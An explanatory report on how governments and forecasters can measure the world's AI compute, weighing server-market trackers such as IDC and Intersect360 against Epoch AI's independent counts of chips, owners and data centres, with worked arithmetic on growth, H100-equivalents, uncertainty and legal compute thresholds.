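# Using supercomputer rankings and server market data to monitor AI compute

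## What AI compute is and what a monitor needs to know about it

AI compute is computing capacity suited to training or running artificial-intelligence models. Most of it comes from accelerators, which are chips that do many simple calculations in parallel, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Frontier AI projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of these chips. Chips and the computing time to run them account for 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI.

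Governments want to know how much of this capacity exists because some of their rules on AI models and chips depend on it. Forecasters want to know because compute is one of the main inputs to AI progress. Neither group has a census to consult, and much of the data they can buy or download was compiled for other purposes. Market-research firms sell server trackers, which are databases that break down each quarter's server sales by vendor, type and region. They also survey the market for high-performance computing (HPC), traditionally large machines for scientific and engineering work. Computer scientists rank the fastest supercomputers. More recently, researchers have begun to count AI chips and data centres directly, and legislators have begun to demand reports from AI developers.

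### One chip, from factory to user

Designers at a company such as Nvidia work on the physical layout of a leading AI chip for a year or longer and then share the files with a fabrication plant, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the policy think tank IAPS. The plant nearly always belongs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the logic circuits on a silicon wafer and joins them in one package with fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. The main exception is Huawei, which relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC.

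Nvidia then sells the finished chip, which creates the first record. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, chip companies book revenue when they deliver hardware to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler rather than the company that will run the chip. Analysts often use that revenue to estimate how many chips were sold. For example, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates the chip company AMD's sales by dividing its estimated AI-chip revenue by estimated prices.

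The assembler mounts several accelerators in a server, alongside ordinary processors and network cards, and sells the server. Server trackers, such as the one from the market-research firm IDC, record this second sale. The buyer may be a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google. It may also be a neocloud, a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips. The price of the server includes the price of the chips, so adding chip revenue to server revenue would count the chips twice. Money figures from later in the supply chain also cover more equipment. In its work on component costs, Epoch AI counts the logic die, packaging, memory and board as part of the chip, but not networking, host processors, storage, cooling or the building.

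Thousands of servers connected by a fast network form a cluster, or supercomputer. Its operator can run High Performance Linpack (HPL), a linear-algebra test, and submit the result to the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the 500 fastest machines with submitted or otherwise accepted results. Both steps are voluntary, so a company can train models on a cluster without ever running the test.

The cluster is housed in a data centre, which is hard to hide if it is large. Epoch AI uses commercial satellite images, permits and company disclosures to estimate a site's power capacity and compute. A current accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a whole facility draws about twice as much power as its accelerators, so a 100-megawatt site can power about 50,000 accelerators. A building can appear in satellite images before its chips are installed.

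The user comes last and often rents from the owner. Official reports mostly cover this step. In the European Union, for instance, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must notify the European Commission once training passes a set amount of compute. The notice covers a model, not a stock of chips, so a data centre that only runs finished models never triggers one.

Weeks or months can pass between the delivery of chips and the start of a cluster's work, on top of the time the assembler needs. Two sources may therefore give different figures for the same quarter even though both are right. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, each quarter's additions are about 26% larger than the last quarter's, so a one-quarter lag would make a chip count about 26% higher than a server count. Anyone comparing sources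 has to allow for this lag before drawing conclusions about coverage, the share of the world's AI compute that a source records.

### Units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster. The two are easy to confuse. Engineers rate hardware in FLOP/s, while the laws described below refer to the total FLOP used to train a model.

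A speed in FLOP/s means little without the precision, which is the number of bits used to represent each number. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles a chip's throughput. HPL uses 64-bit numbers, as does much scientific work, while AI developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or even 4-bit ones. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 800 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and You et al. assume that the same chip performs about twice as many at 8 bits.

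To compare different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia GPU that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. About one and a half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips equal one H100-equivalent. By late 2025, Nvidia accounted for about half of the AI chips sold but, measured in H100-equivalents, more than 66% of the computing capacity.

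A weakness of H100-equivalents is that they are based on paper specifications. Memory and the links between chips also limit what a machine can do, especially when it runs models rather than training them. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of research summaries, includes a November 2026 estimate that capacity for "agentic inference" (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A monitor who counts only H100-equivalents would miss much of the growth in agentic inference capacity.

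### Shipments and the installed base

Trackers and chip-sales estimates record shipments, a flow. A government that asks how much compute exists is asking about the installed base, the stock of equipment in place at a given time. One identity connects them:

stock this year = stock last year + shipments − retirements

Suppose a country starts with 100 equally powerful accelerators. In the first year, buyers receive 60 more and retire 10, which leaves 150. In the second year, they again receive 60 and retire 10, which leaves 200. Sales were flat in the second year, but the stock grew by a third. If each of the second year's 60 new chips does the work of two older ones, the stock is still 200 chips, but its capacity, measured in older chips, is 150 + 120 − 10 = 260. A headline about "growth in the AI server market" could refer to unit sales, the number of chips in the stock, their total capacity,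 or revenue, which changes at yet another rate.

Retirements are the hardest term to observe. Epoch AI does not model them, arguing that recent shipments are much larger than older ones. The arithmetic supports this for now. If shipments of capacity grow 2.5-fold every year, the latest two years make up 84% of everything ever shipped, and even if owners had scrapped every older chip, the running total would overstate the stock by less than a fifth. The shortcut would fail in a slower market, where a monitor would need to know how long chips last. At 20% growth a year, for example, the latest two years would make up only 31% of the total.

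### Why rules and forecasts depend on compute

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest AI models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, and that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Forecasters extend such trends to judge what developers will be able to train and when, but the supply of chips limits how long these trends can continue.

Legislators have used training compute as a trigger for legal duties because a developer can estimate it before a model is finished. In December 2026 such thresholds apply in the European Union and in California. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that the model will reach it, and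 may argue that the presumption should not apply to its model. A lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, is an indicative test of whether a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

The European threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, despite calls from experts and EU governments. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* lists the threshold as "currently under review". A study for the Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose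 AI Models*, had already proposed regular reviews.

California's law, SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Eastgate Software's *U.S. AI Regulations in 2026* (2026). New York enacted its RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to bring it close to California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) lists the same 10²⁶ threshold for a frontier model in both states. Some observers worry that companies will stay just under the threshold, as Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* reports. A regulator would find that hard to detect without an independent estimate of a company's computing capacity.

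World totals are too coarse to reveal a single cluster that could cross the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations. An H100 has a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so ten thousand of them running at a third of that speed would reach the threshold in about 17 days. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, so such a cluster would be less than a tenth of one per cent of the total.

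Export controls apply to the chips themselves. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has tightened and loosened the rules several times since. The limits depend on a chip's performance. Nvidia designed a weaker model, the H20, to comply with them, according to the think tank IFP. Officials who enforce these rules need to find out where particular chips went, which a growth rate for the world market does little to show.

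### Five questions for a monitor

A monitor of AI compute has five things to find out:

1. How much is there in total?
2. How fast is it growing?
3. Who owns it?
4. Where is it?
5. Who uses it, and for what?

Most AI developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the compute they use. For example, SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, a large data centre, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user. Even with an exact count of Google's chips, a monitor would not know how Google divides them between its own AI laboratory, its search and advertising products, and its cloud customers. For this reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats use separately from ownership.

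A machine's location is also a poor guide to who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a dataset paper, notes that cloud customers can remotely use many of the machines on its map. Epoch AI notes in its work on smuggling that US rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent compute outside China, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions screening.

Estimates of China's share of AI compute range from about 5% to 15%, depending on what is measured, when, and how. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to an estimate that leaves out smuggled chips. About 10% of the AI compute shipped since 2022 has ended up in China, according to an estimate based on customs records that includes chips made there. In the database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), China had 15% of the total performance of AI supercomputers.

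The information a monitor needs to provide depends on who will use it. A forecaster estimating whether the world's capacity will double in nine months or two years may need only the total and its growth, and can tolerate an error of some tens of per cent if it stays the same from year to year. A forecaster of the largest training run also needs to know how much compute one company can combine. An electricity planner needs to know where the compute is. Export-control officers need to know the owner, location and user for individual shipments. A regulator with a training threshold mostly needs to know the user and the purpose, since the same cluster may be used to train a new model one month and to answer customers' queries the next.

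People who study AI compute disagree about which data to use to monitor it. Some think commercial market figures are enough to estimate the total and its growth. Others think researchers must count chips and sites independently, because figures compiled for the server industry and for scientific computing leave out too much of AI. A third group thinks only mandatory reporting is enough, because nobody outside a company can establish who is using its machines and for what.

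## The case for following market trackers

A monitor who needs only the world total and its growth may be able to use published market data instead of doing their own count. Market-research firms have sold figures on server sales for decades, and the best-known series is IDC's Worldwide Quarterly Server Tracker. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) reports that server revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $166.3 billion, up 52.0% from a year earlier. Most of it came from servers with accelerators: $87.4 billion from those with GPUs and $27.5 billion from those with other built-in accelerators, such as custom chips. The United States accounted for 67.4% of all server revenue and China for about 16%. IDC published these figures for free, ten weeks after the quarter ended.

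### Why the figures may be good enough

Commercial trackers cover many vendors and countries. IDC (2025) advertises more than 60 trackers, which together follow over 3,000 vendors in more than 95 countries and regions. The data sheet for IDC's *Worldwide Quarterly Enterprise Infrastructure Tracker* (2023), which covers servers and storage, lists 66 countries and territories by name.

The series are also long. In *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Soars 19.9% in Q3* (2017), IDC reported server revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2017. Quarterly revenue has since grown nearly tenfold in under nine years, or about 30% a year. Because the series cover quiet periods as well as the AI boom, they show forecasters how the market behaves when buyers slow down, which the figures since 2023 alone cannot do. In *It's Harder To Hear The Pulse In The Server Market*, for example, the trade journalist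 Morgan (2021) reported that revenue rose by only 1.5% in the fourth quarter of 2020.

Incomplete figures can still give the right growth rate, provided that the firm keeps its definitions and methods the same:

measured growth factor = true growth factor × (coverage this year ÷ coverage last year)

A tracker that misses a fifth of the market every year still measures growth correctly, so if the market grows by 52%, the tracker shows 52%. If its coverage slips from 80% to 70% during that year, it shows growth of only 33%.

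IDC's customers also have good reason to complain about errors. Server makers use trackers to measure their market share and set sales quotas, as IDC tells prospective clients. They also use trackers to study competitors, according to a profile of IDC on the trade site DataCenterNews. For the second quarter of 2026, IDC credited Dell with $22.2 billion of server revenue, a 13.4% share. Dell's managers know what they sold and would notice if that figure were badly wrong, while few academic datasets have readers with such good private information.

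This check works best for brand-name vendors. ODM Direct, IDC's category for contract manufacturers that sell straight to large buyers, took 53.9% of the quarter's revenue, but the free table reports it as a single line. A monitor can partly make up for this by tracking the buyers' spending. The research firm Dell'Oro sells a quarterly report on data-centre capital spending by each of the ten largest cloud providers, with accelerated servers as a separate item, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026). If cloud companies' spending and server makers' revenue diverged for several quarters, one of the series would probably be wrong.

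### How the firms build their figures

IDC discloses little about its methods. Fernandez (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Spending Reached a Record $86B in Q3 2025*, says in one sentence that IDC models vendors' products and markets and draws on its analysts around the world. Morgan presumed that the figures come from vendors and market checks, and that this explained why IDC took nearly three months to publish them at the time. For contract manufacturers, IDC also researches the component supply chain. Its local analyst coverage can be thin. DataCenterNews reported, in an undated article that describes servers as a declining market, that one analyst covered them for both Australia and New Zealand.

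IDC sets out its counting rules in a taxonomy that it sells. The contents list includes sections on how to recognise units and revenue, which vendor gets credit for a sale, and which exchange rates apply. These rules matter because one company may build a server that another sells under its own brand. IDC's public *Research methodologies* page mostly lists the kinds of report the company sells. IDC does not state there, or in its press releases, how many vendors supply data, how much of each total is its own estimate, or how large the error might be. This may not matter to a vendor that can check its own line, but it leaves a government with no basis for calculating a margin of error for the total.

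451 Research, part of S&P Global, is more open about how it estimates the AI infrastructure market. Its analysts start with supply-side data, including interviews with 163 vendors, then add estimates from Visible Alpha, a financial data service, and their own modelling. They compare the results with surveys of buyers, according to S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026).

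Hyperion Research, which specialises in HPC, surveys both buyers and suppliers, and its published market series starts in 2005 (Hyperion Research, 2025). Its brochure *Service Offerings* (2019) describes a regular study that covered more than 1,000 HPC systems at over 100 customer sites.

Intersect360 Research, a competitor of Hyperion, relies heavily on surveys of the people who use the machines. *Five Big Questions for HPC-AI in 2025*, by its chief executive (Snell, 2025), describes a survey of more than 400 companies in the United States and Europe with annual revenues of at least $10 million each. For 2026 the firm studied 458 companies, according to Techzine's *Investments in AI data centers to total 27.5 billion in 2026*. Such surveys are a reasonable way to learn what a manufacturer or a bank spends on computing, but they cannot measure what Google or Meta spends. According to Techzine,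 hyperscalers and specialised AI clouds account for about $216 billion of the more than $300 billion that Intersect360 estimated for 2025, or roughly 70%. Intersect360 says it also does supplier-based research, but its press releases do not explain how it arrives at the hyperscale figure.

### Free headlines, paid detail

IDC's press releases contain world and regional totals and the revenue of the five largest vendors. According to IDC's 2023 data sheet, subscribers to its infrastructure tracker can also break down sales by country, by type of buyer (hyperscalers are one category) and by whether the equipment sits at the customer's own site, a service provider's or a shared facility. They get unit figures as well as revenue, data on the top 15 vendors and a five-year forecast. Some of this helps show who owns AI compute and where it is, which the free figures barely cover. IDC's nine-page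 guide to how it defines the ODM Direct category costs $7,500.

Free access also depends on the firm's commercial interests. For the fourth quarter of 2020, IDC replaced its usual public tables with commentary and two charts. By counting pixels in the charts, Morgan estimated that contract manufacturers had shipped 29% of the quarter's servers, or around 955,000 machines. He thought IDC and its rival Gartner were releasing less because market models are costly to build and a more concentrated industry has fewer customers to pay for them. IDC's 2026 releases include vendor tables again, but the company has no obligation to keep publishing them.

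A government can easily afford a subscription to a market tracker, but most people who read the government's conclusions cannot, so they have to trust the underlying numbers without checking them.

### Who relies on these figures

Analysts of electricity demand are probably the most serious official users of market trackers. The International Energy Agency (IEA) takes its data on the stock and operation of data-centre equipment from IDC, according to its *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025). It combines these data with estimates of how heavily the machines run, then adds cooling and other auxiliary equipment to get total electricity demand. For future demand, its key input is the industry's near-term projections of server shipments, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*.

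The US Congress asked for an update of an earlier government study of data-centre electricity use. The resulting report, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024), uses historical shipment data and previous studies to estimate consumption back to 2014. The next edition, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026), starts from planned equipment shipments and estimates that data centres could use 11.8% of US electricity by 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%.

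This is good evidence that shipment data are useful for planning power supply. It is weaker evidence that they measure AI compute, because a power model requires the number of running machines and the watts they draw, not the number of operations they perform.

Market data also reach people who work on competition between the United States and China. Snell used Intersect360's figures in written testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He wrote that the United States still led by far in making and buying HPC systems, although other indicators showed it falling behind at the leading edge.

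Researchers can also use IDC's totals for China to check whether their separate estimates of the country's chip imports and domestic production are plausible when added together. IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) puts China's AI infrastructure spending in that quarter at $7.8 billion, or 8.7% of the world total. That share falls within the range of 5% to 15% that other methods give for China's share of AI compute, though spending and computing power are different things.

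### One market, several totals

IDC's server tracker is easy to confuse with its AI infrastructure tracker. The server tracker covers every server, including those that run websites and payrolls, and sorts them by hardware. A server counts as accelerated only if it was sold with an accelerator, so it stays in the non-accelerated category if the user adds one later. *Worldwide Server Market finished 2025 with an all-time record* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) puts 2025 revenue for all servers at $444 billion.

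According to Fernandez, the AI infrastructure tracker classifies servers and storage by the workloads they run. It includes systems for developing AI models, systems for running them, and systems for traditional applications with some AI functions. IDC counted $318 billion of spending in 2025, up from $153 billion in 2024, and $89.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Servers made up 97.6% of that quarter's spending. These are largely the same machines as in the server tracker, so adding the two totals would count them twice. AI servers came to about 71% of the $122.6 billion that Seminara and Fernandez (2026) reported for all servers that quarter.

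A monitor who used the wrong tracker could misread the growth of AI. IDC's figures for the second quarter of 2026 imply that revenue from accelerated servers grew by about 50% in a year, while revenue from ordinary servers grew by about 56%, partly because memory had become more expensive. The overall growth rate of 52.0% was close to the rate for accelerated servers only because revenue from ordinary servers also grew unusually fast.

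The AI tracker is closer to what a monitor wants, but it appears later and it is harder to tell which servers it counts. IDC published its figures for the first quarter of 2026 sixteen weeks after the quarter ended. In that release, "accelerated" servers with x86 and Arm processors add up to $87.6 billion, the same as the figure for all AI servers. Yet IDC also says that a growing share of AI demand is for servers without GPUs, including clusters that have only ordinary processors. A reader without the paid taxonomy cannot tell whether the total includes those clusters.

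Other firms draw the boundary differently. A Hyperion analyst told Feldman (2017, *The Intersection of HPC, Analytics, and AI*) that the firm defines HPC as work that scientists, engineers or data analysts do on technical servers. Its market total includes storage, software, maintenance and cloud spending as well as servers. *Market Update* (Joseph, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this market at over $70 billion in 2025, up 16.9%, with on-premises servers at just under $30 billion.

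Hyperion's largest segment in 2025 was supercomputers costing $10 million to $150 million, with sales of $9.5 billion. *SC24 HPC/AI Market Update* (Joseph, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of Colossus, an AI cluster with 100,000 H100s, at about $3 billion. That is 20 times the top of the segment's price range and almost a third of its 2025 sales.

Intersect360 Research's *AI Infrastructure Market Grew 60% in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 market for all accelerated, high-performance data-centre infrastructure that serves AI at more than $300 billion. Gartner uses the term "AI infrastructure" far more broadly, and its figure for the same year is $975.6 billion (Tarre, *Gartner sees AI spending hit USD $2.59 trillion in 2026*, 2026), about three times IDC's.

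| Source | What the total covers | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues (Hyperion) | HPC and AI at technical computing sites, including cloud use | Over $70 billion |
| Intersect360 Research | Accelerated data-centre infrastructure for AI | Over $300 billion |
| IDC, AI infrastructure tracker | Servers and storage that run AI | $318 billion |
| S&P Global (451 Research) | AI hardware, software and rented accelerators | $337 billion |
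| Seminara and Fernandez, IDC server tracker | All servers | $444 billion |
| Tarre (Gartner) | AI infrastructure in a much wider sense | $975.6 billion |

Three firms using different methods reached similar totals, between $300 billion and $337 billion, which looks like strong support for the market view. 451 Research includes software and rental, but hardware alone accounts for $298 billion of its total, so the totals would be similar without them.

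The trackers agree less than they appear to. IDC estimated the 2024 market at $153 billion, while Intersect360 Research (2025) put it at $193 billion. As a result, IDC has the market growing by 108% in 2025, a rate that doubles spending in about 11 months, while Intersect360 has it growing by 60%, which takes nearly 18. Estimates by region also differ, with 451 Research placing $201 billion of 2025 revenue in North America and Fernandez expecting $254 billion for the United States alone. Differences in scope may explain part of these gaps, but the press releases give too little detail to show how much. A forecaster therefore has to choose between firms to get a growth rate, which is what trackers are supposed to be best at providing.

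### What happens when a firm redraws its categories

Over a longer period, even a single firm's totals may not be comparable. Intersect360 changed its categories in each of three successive annual releases:

- For 2022, it reported an "HPC-AI" market of $44.4 billion, which left out $17.9 billion of spending by hyperscalers, according to Intersect360 Research's *HPC-AI Market Returns to Pre-Pandemic Growth Rates* (2023).
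- For 2023, Intersect360 Research (2024) reported $85.7 billion, now with hyperscalers included. It counted AI clouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda as hyperscalers.
- For 2024, it reported $193 billion and split the accelerated market into five segments: hyperscale AI, AI-focused clouds, national sovereign AI data centres (which governments own or control), HPC-AI and enterprise AI.
- For 2025, it reported more than $300 billion in four segments, having merged HPC into enterprise AI. The merged segment came to $71.6 billion.

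The first two headline totals give market growth of 93% in 2023. Adding the missing hyperscale spending raises the 2022 total from $44.4 billion to $62.3 billion and lowers the growth to 38%. Intersect360 itself reported growth of 62.4%, which implies a revised 2022 total of about $52.8 billion. One possible reason this is below $62.3 billion is that the original total included what HPC users paid for cloud services, which would overlap with the cloud companies' own spending on equipment.

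The segments can mislead in the same way. According to Techzine, hyperscalers and AI clouds together spent about $216 billion in 2025, compared with around $120 billion in 2024. But Intersect360's 2024 figure of $121 billion covered hyperscalers alone, with AI clouds in a separate segment. If Techzine's 2024 figure came from there, the apparent growth of 80% is too high.

Hyperion's series has a similar break. In October 2024 the firm began to count "non-traditional" suppliers, among them Nvidia and Supermicro, that sell mostly AI servers for customers' own sites, often to large companies that had not been HPC users. Joseph, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *HPC/AI Market Update*, reported that this made the market 36.7% larger. For 2023, the change added $5.5 billion in previously uncounted sales to the $15 billion of on-premises servers from traditional suppliers. Until then, anyone using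 the series to follow AI would have missed servers sold by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

The firms had sensible reasons for these changes. In the survey that Snell described, 86% of the organisations with a budget for HPC or AI had budgets for both, so a boundary between the two no longer meant much. If a firm had kept its old categories, its figures would have been consistent but would have described a market that no longer existed. This somewhat weakens the argument that trackers are useful because their definitions are consistent, since AI itself forced the firms to revise those definitions.

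Analysts can avoid comparing totals from different releases by multiplying together the growth rates that the firm calculates for each year. Intersect360's rates of 62.4%, 121% and 60.1% imply that the market grew about 5.7-fold from 2022 to 2025, while its headline totals imply growth of at least 6.8-fold. The lower figure is safer, but it depends on Intersect360 having revised each previous year's total properly, and its press releases omit the revised totals.

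## The case for counting chips and data centres independently

Epoch AI is the most visible advocate of counting AI chips and the data centres that house them instead. Since November 2025 it has released free databases of large AI data centres, chip sales, chip owners, chip users and chip imports by country. Together these cover all five of the monitor's questions, whereas server revenue mainly helps with the total and its growth. Epoch AI also publishes its code, price assumptions and a log of corrections, so a reader who doubts a figure can change an assumption and rerun the calculation.

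### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter and splits it into networking and "Compute", which is mostly accelerators. Compute revenue grew from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later. Epoch AI converts this money into computing power in four steps:

1. Subtract software and cloud services, which make up an assumed 1% to 5% of Compute revenue.
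2. Split the rest between chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors each quarter.
3. Divide each model's revenue by its average price to get the number of chips.
4. Convert that number into H100-equivalents.

In the quarter that ended in April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s, the weakened model for China. That was about 13% of Compute revenue, so total Compute revenue was roughly $35 billion. Nvidia said that its new Blackwell generation made up nearly 70% of that, or about $25 billion. At Epoch AI's price range of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, this would buy between 600,000 and 750,000 Blackwell chips. Each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the middle of the range is about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

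At about $11,400 per chip, H20 revenue corresponds to 400,000 chips. But an H20 has only 15% of an H100's 8-bit speed, so the 400,000 chips add just 60,000 H100-equivalents. The H20s brought in nearly a fifth as much revenue as the Blackwells but provided less than a twenty-fifth as much computing power. An analyst who used one average price for all the chips would get a very wrong estimate of computing power.

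Prices are harder to estimate than revenue. Published estimates for the H100 range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some include part of the cost of the surrounding server. Epoch AI settled on $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024. For the GB200, the most common form of the first Blackwell chips, its evidence suggested $35,000 to $40,000, and it widened this range in a way it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

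The researchers use a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the uncertainty in the number of chips. The simulation draws each price and each revenue share at random from its range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The middle 90% of the results form the 90% interval.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwells through October, excluding China. These figures provide a check on Epoch AI's model, which estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The two errors partly cancel in H100-equivalents, so the model's total is about 7% below Nvidia's.

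This is a good result, but the Hopper count is not an independent test of the method. According to its changelog, Epoch AI found a coding error in January 2026 that had made prices for 2024 and 2025 too high. Fixing it would have pushed the Hopper count further above Nvidia's figure, so the researchers raised their price assumptions slightly, which kept the count almost the same as before. The Blackwell count, which is still 15% too low, is a better test of the method's accuracy.

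AMD's accounts are less helpful because they combine AI chips and ordinary server processors in one division. The company said its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but for most quarters outsiders have to guess the split. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI assumes that AI chips made up between 25% and 40% of the division's $3.24 billion in revenue.

### Google, Amazon and Huawei

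Google does not say how many TPUs it has. It buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that turns Google's designs into finished products, so Epoch AI starts its estimate with Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025 and said that around 65% of this, or $13 billion, came from custom accelerators. Analysts attribute about 90% of that, or roughly $12 billion, to Google.

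No public price exists for a TPU sold to Google, so the researchers build one up from its parts: the logic die, the memory, the packaging and the circuit board. They then add Broadcom's profit using a simple formula:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60% margin. The TPUv7 costs an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make, which gives a median price estimate of $12,000. Outside estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

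The split between TPU models is even less certain because it relies heavily on conversations with experts. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised this split and its assumptions about Broadcom's margins. The estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5% and Google's spending barely changed, but the TPUs' total computing power rose by 36% because the new split contained more of the faster models.

The method failed at first for Amazon. As of January 2026, Amazon had not published a total for Trainium2, its main AI chip. You and colleagues estimated that two data centres Amazon had built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about 1.3 million of the chips. They guessed that this was about half of all Trainium2s and arrived at 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. A note in Epoch AI's data table described the team as "relatively confident" that the total was above 2 million.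 In February, Amazon announced that the figure was 1.4 million.

Epoch AI now estimates that the two sites held about 1 million Trainium2s at the end of 2025, nearly three-quarters of Amazon's total. The original count of chips at the sites was therefore about a quarter too high, but more of the error came from the guess that the sites held only half of Amazon's Trainium2s. The resulting overestimate added roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, or about 5%, to the world total.

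Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and relies on other analysts, who disagree. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 of Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, and 152,000 of the older 910B. Bernstein, a brokerage, expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000, though it may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis, whose work is much more detailed, and estimates 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's numbers would give fewer than 400,000, so the interval is too narrow to cover the possibility that Epoch AI relied on the wrong analyst.

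Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, includes unit sales in its annual report, which makes its chips much easier to count. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about 110,000 of them to Cambricon's main AI accelerator.

### The total, its growth and the margin of error

Most of the 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it, according to Epoch AI. The estimates for the third quarter of 2025, as Epoch AI published them in January 2026, show how much this varies between chips:

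| Chip | Units, central estimate | 90% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 541,000 | 461,000–638,000 | 1.4 |
| Google TPUv6e | 729,000 | 563,000–921,000 | 1.6 |
| Google TPUv7 | 51,000 | 24,000–78,000 | 3.3 |
| AMD MI300X | 46,000 | 28,000–67,000 | 2.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 150,000 | 125,000–175,000 | 1.4 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 575,000 | None given | – |

Huawei's interval is as narrow as Nvidia's, although the evidence for it is far weaker. Epoch AI warns readers not to take the Huawei intervals too literally. Adding up more quarters doesn't necessarily shrink the errors either. If the assumed price of a chip is too high, the count will be too low in every quarter that chip was on sale.

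The chips in Epoch AI's January 2026 total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents would by themselves draw over 10 gigawatts at full load. This total left out most of the last quarter of 2025, because the Nvidia and Broadcom accounts behind it ended in October and early November. Epoch AI has since put cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents, more than half of them sold in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that only about 16 million of these were running at the end of 2025, assuming that chips take a quarter to install.

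Growth has also slowed. In early 2026 Epoch AI reported that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), or doubled every seven months, based on an exponential trend fitted to the computing power sold each quarter. In October, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, gave a rate of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The older figure is higher because it includes the surge of 2023. The January data already showed the slowdown, with quarterly sales rising from 0.9 million H100-equivalents in early 2024 to 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, or about 2.6-fold a year.

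A forecaster has to choose the starting year carefully. Over two years, growth of 3.3-fold a year multiplies sales by almost 11, while growth of 2.5-fold multiplies them by just over 6. At the lower rate, the cumulative total would reach about 45 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

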